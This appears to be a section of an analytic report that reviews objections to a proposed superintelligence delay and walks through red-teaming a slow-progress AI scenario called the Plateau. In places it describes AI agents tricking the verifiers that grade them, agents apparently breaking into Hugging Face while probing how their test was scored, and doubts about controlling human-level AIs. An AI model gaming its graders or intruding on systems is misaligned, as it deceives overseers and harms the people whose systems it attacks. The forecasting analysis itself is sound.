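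The case for a ten-year delay to superintelligence depends on how much it would lower the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die over ten years, equal to roughly 7.5% of the people now alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, and we count only people alive today, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 7.5 percentage points. Qubit reports that the team puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10–30%, so the plan would have to remove between a quarter and three quarters of that risk. On this rough calculation, someone who puts the chance at 1% should reject the delay. The delay would probably lead to far fewer than 600 million deaths, however, because expert-level AI would save many lives in the meantime.

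Other critics think the plan allows far too much. One LessWrong reader wanted to stop researchers from sharing discoveries at all, because a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make AI dangerous on modest hardware. An author replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to them if the political will existed. Another reader couldn't believe that people would still be in charge after ten years alongside millions of human-level AIs. The authors answered that if such AIs can't be controlled, governments should pause at a lower level of capability. This option makes the plan more robust, but it makes the schedule and the expected economic benefits depend on how well control works.

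### Which objections changed the plan?

Few of the objections led to a visible change. The table also includes some smaller objections from LessWrong.

| Objection | Authors' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The plan doesn't cite the earlier deterrence proposal | Promised a footnote | Absorbed |
| A chart's "employment rate" is misleading | Added an explanation | Absorbed |
| Extra chips make a breakdown more dangerous | Suggested a version that limits chips | Conceded in part |
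| China may not want a deal | Agreed this would weaken their argument | Conceded in part |
| Dismantling chip factories would be safer | "Plausibly as good or better" | Conceded in part |
| The story assumes that superintelligence will be good at philosophy | Wished they had thought about it more carefully | Conceded in part |
| Countries have no procedure for settling disputes | Preferred to leave this flexible, but invited proposals | Rejected |
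| The plan gives governments too much power | Argued that most alternatives are worse | Rejected |
| Delay costs too much | Argued that expert-level AI brings benefits fast enough | Rejected |
| Hidden research needs a measured limit | None | Unanswered |
| A failed deal would leave China stronger | None in the list of further work | Unanswered |

The absorbed objections are the easiest to fix. Some of the partial concessions could lead to a different plan, but the authors mostly treated them as ideas for other scenarios. One was to regulate AI in the United States first and seek a deal with China later if necessary, which Larsen said was similar to Ngo's suggestion. Politicians could adopt the team's August proposals for domestic regulation without waiting for China.

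## How would you red-team a new scenario?

Plan A's critics worked separately, and each attacked the part that bothered them most. A group that wants to test a whole scenario needs to work through it in a set order. The example here is "The Plateau", the slow-progress scenario from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank that asked 20 experts to challenge its drafts. The exercise is an illustration written for this report, and no panel met to carry it out. Other people could reasonably reach different verdicts.

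### Who does what, and in what order

1. A reader with no strong view of the scenario summarises it, and the authors correct the summary.
2. Two people separately list the dated claims and work out which depend on which, then compare notes.
3. The same two people remove each premise in turn and ask whether the ending survives.
4. Four to six others hold a pre-mortem. At least one of them should really disbelieve the scenario.
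5. Someone who missed the pre-mortem checks its answers against the evidence, keeping what people knew at publication apart from what they learned later.
6. The authors write their best defence. If they decline, someone who finds the scenario convincing does it for them.
7. A critic writes a rival version that changes one premise.
8. An editor puts the surviving objections in a table and sends it to the authors.

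The pre-mortem group shouldn't see the results of step 3, because they may find a premise that the first two people missed. They should also finish before anyone looks up current figures, or they will tend to name only the failures that the figures confirm.

### A fair summary

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, describe five possible futures, each with two endings. In one, the Plateau, AI companies use up the good text on the internet, and making models bigger improves them less than before. The companies rely more on trial-and-error training, in which software called a verifier grades the AI's attempts. This works well for maths and code, but every kind of task needs its own verifier, and the AI often learns to trick the verifier instead of doing the task. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, therefore lose track of long jobs. A trade war and a weak economy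 make investors cautious, and funding for the largest data centres runs out.

In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last, enormous training run. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash and many start-ups fold, but people keep using cheap, helpful AI tools, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary part of life. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, other people remove its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack businesses and local governments.

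Software teams in the Plateau routinely use coding agents by mid-2026, so a critic who attacked it as a story about AI fizzling out would be misreading it. CFG announced the whole study with a press release headed *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible*.

### The dated claims and how they connect

These are the main claims that a reader could check:

- **Late 2025:** accountants use AI agents every day, and one European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders.
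- **Early 2026:** companies find it harder to raise money for huge data centres.
- **Mid-2026:** the largest public models have used well over 10^27 calculations in training, more than 100 times as many as GPT-4.
- **Late 2026:** progress has flattened further, and companies lack the data and money to train ever-larger models.
- **Early 2027:** FrontierAI starts a run five times larger than that of any public model.
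- **From mid-2027, in "A bright winter":** the run disappoints and AI shares crash. Investors cautiously return during 2028.

The claims form a chain. Good data runs short, so making models larger stops helping enough to be worthwhile. Verifiers are easy to trick, so trial-and-error training can't make up the difference. Agents stay unreliable, firms adopt them slowly, and investors who were already nervous stop paying for bigger training runs. Companies then make their existing models smaller and share them. The last big training run fails, stock prices crash, and people get time to adapt.

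Writing out the chain exposes an apparent contradiction. In late 2026 an "investment drought" stops companies from training larger models, yet a few weeks later one of them begins the largest run so far. The numbers behind the scenario don't obviously fit either. CFG starts from 4.6 × 10^26 calculations in 2024 and uses 2.5-fold annual growth for the Plateau, with a slowdown factor of 0.7. If the first year gets the full 2.5-fold growth and each later year's multiple is 0.7 times the last, the largest run in 2026 uses

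4.6 × 10^26 × 2.5 × 1.75 ≈ 2 × 10^27

calculations, and the largest in 2027 is only about 1.2 times bigger. CFG lists several events for which it departed from its growth rates, but FrontierAI's run isn't one of them.

The authors may have a good answer, so a reviewer should ask them before calling it an error. In their story, companies had paid for the data centres before the downturn, and the largest runs of 2026 could have been private. The answer matters little, since the story would barely change if the run were twice as large as its predecessors.

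### Removing the premises one at a time

The table applies the test to "A bright winter":

| Premise removed | What happens to the ending | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers are easy to trick, so agents stay unreliable | Agents take on long jobs, and progress continues | Yes |
| Good data runs out | Larger models keep improving, and the 2027 run may succeed | Yes, but less than it seems |
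| Firms adopt AI slowly | Higher revenue may keep investors interested, and people have less time to adapt | Partly |
| Investors lose interest | No funding collapse, but AI still improves slowly and becomes ordinary | Only for the crash |
| Trade war and weak economy | Investors lose patience later | No |
| A European company nearly catches up | Europe matters less, but AI still plateaus | No |

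The shortage of data matters less than it seems because, by mid-2026 in the story, companies use most of their AI chips for trial-and-error training. This training needs tasks with checkable answers more than new text. If verifiers worked well for most kinds of task, AI could keep improving after the text ran out. The ending therefore depends more on the premise that agents stay unreliable than on any other premise.

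In "Decentralised mayhem", the authors drop that premise themselves. FrontierAI's agent becomes reliable, and within a year hackers are overwhelming companies with similar software. This isn't really a plateau, so a government official who reads only the scenario's name could prepare for a quiet decade and overlook the attacks.

CFG's method also makes it hard to isolate the effect of money. The nine yes-or-no questions behind its scenarios don't include whether data runs out or the world economy falls into crisis. CFG classed both as background causes, so it never varied either on its own.

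### The pre-mortem

The leader announces that it is late 2026 and the Plateau has failed badly. Everyone writes down why. These answers are invented for the exercise:

- Agents got much better at long tasks, even though they still tricked their verifiers.
- Companies improved their models without much larger training runs.
- The biggest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their other profits, so nervous investors couldn't stop them.
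- The authors put several gloomy guesses together because they made a neat story, and didn't ask whether one could come true without the others.

The last answer is a flaw in the authors' reasoning. The leader should ask everyone for at least one answer of this kind, because people doing pre-mortems tend to blame outside events.

### Checking the answers

Spending on data centres has risen sharply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Customers are spending more too, with sales at Amazon's cloud business up 39% over the year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

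But the companies can no longer cover all of this from their own profits. A year earlier, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter after their investments, but this time they were about $45 billion short, Finance.ua reports. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) adds that five large technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

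Investors then quickly lost confidence. In June, Associated Press' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026) had already described buyers having second thoughts. The S&P 500 index still reached a record on 6 October, but by late November it had fallen 11.6%, according to Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*. On 25 November, Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported a yield of almost 18% on one set of bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. At that rate, a company would struggle to borrow for another data centre.

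A reviewer should put a date on every verdict and be wary of judging a four-year scenario by one month's share prices. A panel that met in early October would probably have called the funding premise false, but seven weeks later it might have called the premise late.

The evidence on capabilities is worse for the Plateau. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can work out many unfamiliar games for itself. Agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, which they couldn't have done if they easily lost track of long jobs.

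The same attack also supports part of the scenario. The agents' apparent interest in how their test was scored closely resembles the verifier-tricking in the Plateau. Özcan and colleagues correctly expected this habit. Their mistake was expecting it to keep agents weak, since a very capable agent can still cheat.

The pre-mortem's answer about training runs may also be right. The AI 2027 team tentatively guesses that companies recently went a year without making training runs much larger, as the Plateau describes. If that's right, their models improved anyway. CFG itself had warned that computing power and capability needn't grow together.

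Higher cloud sales don't refute the premise of slow adoption. They show that companies are buying computing power, but not that they have reorganised their work around AI.

### What could a reviewer have known in 2025?

CFG stopped adding material in April 2025, and the dated version of the scenarios came out on 10 July, so it would be unfair to criticise CFG for not knowing about Astra, the Hugging Face attack or the spending figures for 2026. A reviewer could still have used CFG's own publications to raise two objections at the time.

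The Plateau explains why AI progress might slow, but not why it would slow by late 2026 instead of 2028. In its background notes to the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations cites METR's seven-month doubling time for AI's time horizons. If that continued from mid-2025 to the end of 2026, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(18/7), or about six. For the scenario to hold, this trend had to slow almost immediately.

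The other concerns funding. According to the same notes, the four largest technology companies spent almost €150 billion on AI infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2024, with about €220 billion forecast for 2025. For funding to dry up within a year or so, companies would have had to cancel plans they had already announced.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, which uses figures up to about early 2025, judged that the rapid advance in capabilities "appears sustainable". But it also called reliability a key challenge, and the background notes mention observers who thought AI was already short of good data. A fair reviewer in 2025 would have accepted the Plateau as possible but questioned its dates.

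### The best defence

The authors could first point out that they never called the Plateau likely. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it, because it wanted officials to think through all five futures. A scenario can help officials prepare even if it never happens. CFG's later report, *AI Preparedness*, uses the scenarios to pick policies that hold up in all of them. For example, it considers a single European capital market critical if a few companies dominate AI, and useful but less urgent in a Plateau.

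Other institutions still take a slowdown seriously. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) finds it plausible that progress will stall by 2030. In August 2026, appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* gave its own version of a plateau only a 5% probability, but governments prepare for less likely events.

A defender of "A bright winter" could also say that it dates its share crash too late. The story puts the crash in mid-2027, but the falls of November 2026 may be the start of it.

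I find the point about probability a convincing defence of including the Plateau. It doesn't excuse weak links in the story, because officials can't learn much from an incoherent scenario. The claim that events are late is less convincing. Analysts quoted in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* blame debt, doubtful profits and American voters' hostility to data centres, but they don't say that AI has stopped improving. If investors leave because AI costs too much, that would confirm the forecast about investment but not the one about technology. The scenario should also include a deadline, because without one the forecast can't be proved wrong.

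### A rival version

This version removes only the premise that agents stay unreliable. Data still runs short, firms still adopt AI slowly, and investors still lose interest.

> In late 2025, AI companies learn to combine several verifiers so that an agent can't easily trick them all. Skills from one kind of task begin to carry over to others. By late 2026 an agent can work alone for days, but most firms need years to reorganise around such agents, and sales fall far short of the cost of new data centres. Early in 2027, lenders lose patience. FrontierAI cancels its giant training run because nobody will finance it. Shares crash, and small data-centre operators go bankrupt. The three richest AI companies buy the bankrupt operators' chips cheaply and set agents to work on better algorithms, which need less new text than larger models do. Newspapers announce an AI winter, and governments shelve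 their plans for regulation. Inside the three companies, research speeds up. They stop giving away older models, because even those could help a competitor. In 2029 most people still think of AI as a cheap assistant, but the best agents are far ahead of anything the public can use, and the three companies decide who gets them.

Investors leave in both versions, but in this one AI ends up controlled by three companies instead of widely shared. This suggests that the calm ending depends much more on weak agents than on scarce money. It isn't proof, because the writer chose to have the companies stop sharing their models. Someone else might have let open-source groups buy the bankrupt firms' chips, so a second person should continue the story from the same first paragraph.

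### When to stop

The group should stop once the authors have answered the objections in the table. If an answer reveals a new premise that the scenario depends on, the group should repeat steps 3 to 5 for that premise alone. Another meeting won't help if only future events can settle the remaining objections.

The group should reopen the exercise when one of those events happens. The British government did something similar with its 2023 AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* updated them because AI capabilities, investment and world politics had all changed so much.

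These are the five objections to send to the Plateau's authors:

| Claim attacked | Kind of objection | How much depends on it | Best reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay unreliable on long tasks | False load-bearing premise | Almost all of "A bright winter" | Success in tests and hacking doesn't prove that agents can do ordinary office work | Whether agents in ordinary firms can finish week-long jobs without correction by the end of 2027 |
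| Progress stalls without larger training runs | False load-bearing premise | Most of the slowdown | Companies may have done larger runs in secret | Reliable figures for the computing power used to train the best models of 2026 and 2027 |
| Funding dries up by late 2026 | False premise, or a late one | The crash, but not slow progress | Shares and bonds fell sharply in November 2026 | Whether the four largest spenders invest less in 2027 than in 2026 |
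| The largest run yet begins during a funding drought | Internal contradiction | Very little | Companies had already paid for the data centres | An explanation from the authors, who could give one today |
| "Plateau" includes an ending in which AI leaps ahead | Misleading presentation | None of the events, but how officials use the scenario | The two endings were meant to differ | Whether officials who have read the scenario mention the wave of hacking when asked what it warns about |
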